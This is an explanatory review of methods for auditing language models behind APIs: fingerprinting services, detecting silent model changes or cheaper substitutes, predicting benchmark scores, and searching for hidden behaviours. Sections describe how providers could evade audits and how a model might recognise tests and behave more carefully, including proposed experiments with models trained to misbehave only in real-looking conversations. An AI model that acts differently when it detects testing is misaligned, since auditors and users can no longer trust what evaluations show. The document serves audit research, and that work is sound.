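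AdaptPrint did badly on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which often gives very long answers. It compares wording by dividing the number of short word sequences that two answers share by the number that appear in either. Suppose the service's answer has 100 sequences. If the right candidate's answer has 300 and includes 80 of those, its score is 80/320 = 0.25. A wrong candidate with 100 sequences, 45 of which match, scores higher, at 45/155 = 0.29. Dividing by the length of the service's answer alone let the method identify MiMo in 13 of 18 cases, but reduced overall accuracy to 32.4%.

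### Has the model changed?

A customer who knows which model a service started with may only want to check whether it has changed. The best prompts for this are unstable ones, where even a very small change in the weights changes the response.

*LLMmap* looks for prompts that keep working despite small changes, whereas *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts after which two tokens tie as the most likely next token. If an update raises the logit of one of the tied tokens by 0.01, the odds of sampling it over the other become exp(0.01/T) at temperature T. At a temperature of 1, its share of the two rises from 50% to only 50.2%, which would take many thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so three or four samples are enough. If one token's logit had been higher by 1 before the update, the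 same change would have made no visible difference at low temperature, because that token would have been sampled every time both before and after.

Rounding and small variations between runs make exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues find them by sending random single-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce different first words. They sample each of five such prompts 50 times for reference. To check for a change, they send each prompt three more times and compare the distributions. If a prompt's two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks. It will do so on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

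They tested the method, B3IT, on altered versions of nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The alterations ranged from a single step of fine-tuning to heavy pruning. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. MET, an earlier method that compares samples of longer responses, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. On models altered by a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, also reports detecting a single step of fine-tuning, but its method works only with interfaces that return token probabilities.

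Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days in early 2026 and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public log confirms that one of these changes occurred when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. The causes of the others are less certain.

Such a sensitive test can also react to changes that customers don't care about, like new hardware. Frequent checks also raise false alarms by chance, about 88 a year for an hourly test with a 1% false alarm rate. Chauvin and colleagues avoided most of these by counting a change only if the responses had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more.

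### Substituting a cheaper model for some requests

A provider could save money by sending one request in ten to a cheaper model, and a few checks would probably miss this. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such partial substitution that uses ordinary prompts taken from conversations, code and mathematics. The test requires the weights of the advertised model, so it doesn't work for closed models.

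The auditor runs each of the service's responses through a local copy of the advertised model and calculates the surprisal of every token, −log p, where p is the probability the local copy gave that token. For each response, the auditor then computes

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(variance).

Suppose the expected total for a response of this kind from the local copy is 150, with a variance of 100, but the actual total is 185. Then z = 35/10 = 3.5, so the response is unlikely to have come from that model. A high temperature makes all the responses more surprising, so the program first finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero. It then counts the responses with z above 3. One version of the test flags the service if there are more than seven of these among 200 responses. If the provider replaced a tenth of the responses, there would be about 20 substitutes,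 and the test would flag the service only if at least eight of the 200 responses had z above 3.

In 2026, Mei and colleagues tested the method on services that offered Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that appeared honest, and usually well below 1%. To measure detection, they mixed genuine responses with those of other models. With 200 requests and a tenth of the responses replaced, the test detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost every time. It detected the previous Qwen release, Qwen3.6-27B, only 33% of the time from short responses and 69% from long ones. When Qwen3.6's long responses came from its developer's own platform, the test almost never detected them, even when they made up a quarter of the total.

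Honest providers can also fail the test. One service openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. When Mei and colleagues omitted settings that discourage repetition from their list of acceptable settings, the false alarm rate for the model developer's own service reached 26.9%. The result therefore depends on which settings the auditor considers legitimate. A flag is a good reason to ask the provider for an explanation, but it doesn't prove fraud.

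### Can a provider evade these tests?

A provider that wants to hide its model can change the responses. Pasquini and colleagues replaced any response that mentioned a model's name or contained a refusal. This reduced LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but prompts that avoided both kinds of response restored it to about the original level. Thirty everyday instructions chosen at random also worked well, although it took more prompts. A provider would have to alter nearly all of its responses to defeat such a method, which could make the service worse.

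A simpler defence for a dishonest provider is to recognise the test prompts and answer them with the advertised model. The same five single-token prompts sent every hour are easy to spot. Filters designed for other purposes may also block test prompts. An off-topic filter rejected 133 of 144 combinations of LLMmap's prompts and system prompts, compared with three of 54 questions written by AdaptPrint. API-TAIL's ordinary prompts are probably the hardest to recognise, but Mei and colleagues cite work showing that providers can fake a model's fingerprint.

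An independent trial with real opponents could test whether evasion is practical. The organisers could pay several teams to run services that look like ordinary commercial ones. Some teams would serve the advertised model but occasionally change the hardware, settings and system prompts. Others would substitute cheaper models and keep part of the savings if they escaped detection. These cheating teams would have the auditors' code in advance, while the auditors would have a fixed budget and would not know which services ran the advertised model. The organisers would also ask users to rate the responses, since an evasion method that ruins the service would not be worth using.

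### Predicting a benchmark score from 100 questions

*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing a single model on one well-known set of language benchmarks takes more than 4,000 GPU hours. Much of that time goes on questions that nearly all models answer alike. The DISCO method instead selects the questions on which existing models disagree most.

Suppose three models answer four questions, each with three options. The table lists the probability each model gives to A, B and C.

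| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.0 |

The score adds up the highest probability that any model gives to each option. For question 3, that is 0.8 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C, which adds up to 1.7. (Rubinstein and colleagues divide by the number of options, which doesn't affect the ranking here.) Question 4 gets a low score because the models are all unsure in the same way. If we can keep only two questions, we choose 2 and 3, and we don't need to know the right answers to do this.

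A new model then answers only these two questions. It gives probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on both, and these six numbers are its signature. This signature is √0.04 = 0.2 away from Model 1's, compared with 0.86 from Model 2's and 1.26 from Model 3's. If Model 1 scored 72% on the full benchmark, the simplest prediction is that the new model will also score 72%. The real method uses many more models and usually makes its predictions with a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

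Rubinstein and colleagues justify the choice of questions with a theorem about a closely related measure of disagreement, the entropy of the models' average answer minus the average entropy of their answers. Under certain assumptions, this difference equals the information one answer provides about the model's overall score. In the example, it is 0.66 bits for question 2, 0.40 for question 3 and zero for the other two. But the theorem applies to one question at a time, so if a benchmark contained two nearly identical questions, both could rank highly even though the second would add almost no information.

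The researchers used 424 language models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the predictor on models published before 13 January 2024 and tested it on later ones. The table shows the results for MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. A rank correlation of 1 means the method puts the models in exactly the right order.

| 100 questions | Prediction from | Average error | Rank correlation |
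|---|---|---|---|
| Random | share of correct answers | 3.45 points | 0.916 |
| Random | signature | 1.81 points | 0.933 |
| Highest disagreement | signature | 1.07 points | 0.987 |

About two thirds of the reduction in error comes from using the full probabilities instead of counting right answers. Choosing the questions matters more for ranking. Signatures also account for most of the reduction in error on images. With 100 random ImageNet photographs, they reduced the average error from 3.03 points to 0.86, and choosing the photographs by disagreement reduced it to 0.63.

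Signatures require a probability for every option, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. They also don't suit open-ended tasks such as summarising. For these tasks, *Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation* (Ashury-Tahan et al., 2024) groups prompts by how two models' responses differ in meaning. People then compare the responses to a few prompts from each group. This method needed up to 75% fewer human judgements than choosing prompts at random.

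DISCO also needs a large collection of models with known scores. Its rank correlation on MMLU was 0.969 with 100 source models but only 0.652 with three. A greater concern is that new models may differ from old ones. Rubinstein and colleagues cite a comparison in which such methods became much less accurate when the tested models were better than all those used for training. Their split by date partly addresses this, but it covers only one period.

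The best trial would fix the questions and the predictor now and apply them to every major open model released over the next year. An independent group would run the full benchmark for comparison. It should keep the chosen questions secret, because a developer could train a model on 100 questions more easily than on 14,000.

### Maps of language models

A signature can be thought of as a model's position on a map, where models that respond alike are close together. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes such a map, based on one fixed set of texts. Each coordinate is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to one whole text, so models that split text into different tokens can share the map.

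Suppose four texts have log-likelihoods of −10, −12, −9 and −11 under model A, and −11, −12, −10 and −11 under model B. Subtracting B's values from A's gives 1, 0, 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.25. Under model C the values are −12, −11, −11 and −10, and subtracting these from A's gives 2, −1, 2 and −1, with a variance of 2.25.

Half of this variance approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let r be log p(x) − log q(x), where p and q are two models and x is a text drawn from p. The divergence is the average of r over such texts. Since q = p·e⁻ʳ and the probabilities under q add up to 1, the average of e⁻ʳ is 1. For small r, e⁻ʳ is about 1 − r + r²/2, so the average of r is about half the average of r², which is close to half the variance. The divergence of B from A is therefore about 0.125, and that of C from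 A is about 1.125. The approximation is best for models that are close together, and it requires texts similar to those the models would write.

Maps are useful if we can learn something about a model from its neighbours. DISCO provides good evidence that neighbours can predict a model's benchmark scores. When it simply averaged the scores of the models with the nearest signatures, its error on MMLU was 1.82 points with random questions and 1.31 with chosen ones. Both errors are much lower than the error from counting right answers on 100 random questions.

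A map can also identify models from text alone. A second version of LLMmap turns the eight responses into a list of 384 numbers and finds the nearest entry in a database. It was right 91% of the time for models used in its training and 81% for models added to the database later. The second figure matters more in practice because new models appear all the time and retraining for each would be tedious.

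Models that are close together on the map can still differ in important ways. If a model behaves badly only when someone mentions a certain company, and none of the texts mentions that company, the model may appear right next to a harmless one. Finding such behaviour requires searching for the prompts that trigger it.

### Searching for a particular behaviour

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, treat an audit as a search for a prompt x and a response o that together show a certain behaviour. The auditor writes a function φ(x, o) that measures the behaviour. To find a French prompt that leads to an English response, for example, φ would reward French words in x and English words in o. The program then tries to maximise

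φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x),

where p(o | x) is the probability that the model gives this response to this prompt, and λ sets how much that probability counts. Without the second term, the program could pick any French and English text, whether or not the model would ever write it. The program changes the tokens one at a time, with gradients to guide it. The researchers found unexpected pairs of this kind in GPT-2 and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021.

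This search needs the weights, starts again for each new target, and tends to produce strings that nobody would type. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), the research organisation Transluce instead trained language models to write the prompts. An auditor describes the behaviour in ordinary language. One investigator model writes a response that would fit the description, and another writes a prompt that might produce that response. The researchers first train the investigators on examples, then improve them over several rounds using feedback on which prompts worked. A separate language model judges whether the target's response shows the behaviour.

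In one experiment, the descriptions were of signs of psychological disorders, such as persistently picking at one's skin. The researchers made 25 attempts for each description. The judge's ratings gave investigators trained only on examples a success rate of 75.5%. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) studies the same problem in longer conversations.

*AuditBench* (2026) uses models with known hidden behaviours, which makes it easier to tell how much an audit has missed. An investigator agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examines each model 16 times with each set of tools. Some of the tools send the model many varied prompts and return its responses, while others read or change its hidden activations. Readers can therefore compare the two main approaches to probing on the same models, with the same investigator. Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than those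 that arise by accident, so success on this benchmark is only indirect evidence about ordinary models.

### Do the prompts found say anything about ordinary use?

A prompt may succeed because it asks for the behaviour being tested. In one of Transluce's examples, the investigator asked for text about a speaker who can't let go of their possessions, and the target model wrote it. This shows that the model can follow instructions, but is little evidence that it has a tendency to hoard. Repeated attempts also inflate the success rate. If each prompt works 5% of the time, an auditor who needs only one success in 25 attempts will succeed 72% of the time.

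An unnatural prompt is still important evidence for some purposes, because someone who wants to misuse a model can search for such prompts too and may need only one that works. The same prompt may be almost irrelevant to a company that wants to know how often its customers will see false statements.

An independent group could measure how models' behaviour in an audit differs from their behaviour in ordinary use. It would take several hundred prompts from the audit, ask people to express the same requests in their own words, and record how often the models still show the behaviour the audit found. It would also look for that behaviour in a random sample of real conversations, with the users' consent. If 100,000 conversations contained no case, the true rate would very probably be below 3 in 100,000. The audit would be useful for predicting ordinary behaviour if the models it rated worst also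 behaved worst in the conversations.

### What if the model recognises the test?

A capable model may detect that a prompt looks like a test and respond more carefully than usual, so even many good responses are weak evidence of how it behaves with customers. An automated search for more prompts may not help, because it may find ones that are even easier to recognise as tests. The strongest reason to combine prompts with hidden activations is that the activations might show when the model has detected a test. But this requires access to the model's internals, and the signs of detection may be hard to interpret.

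Two experiments would help. In the first, researchers would pair real requests with test prompts on the same subject, matched for length and style. They would check whether the model can tell the tests from the real requests, and whether it behaves differently on the two prompts in each pair. A model that recognises tests but behaves the same way is much less worrying than one that changes its behaviour.

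In the second, one team would train some models to show a bad behaviour all the time, some to show it only when a conversation looks real, and some never to show it. Separate teams would then audit the models without knowing which was which. Some teams would see only the responses, and others would also see the hidden activations. If the teams that saw only responses found the constant behaviour but missed the conditional one, and the teams that also saw activations found both, that would be good evidence that prompts and responses alone are not enough for an audit.
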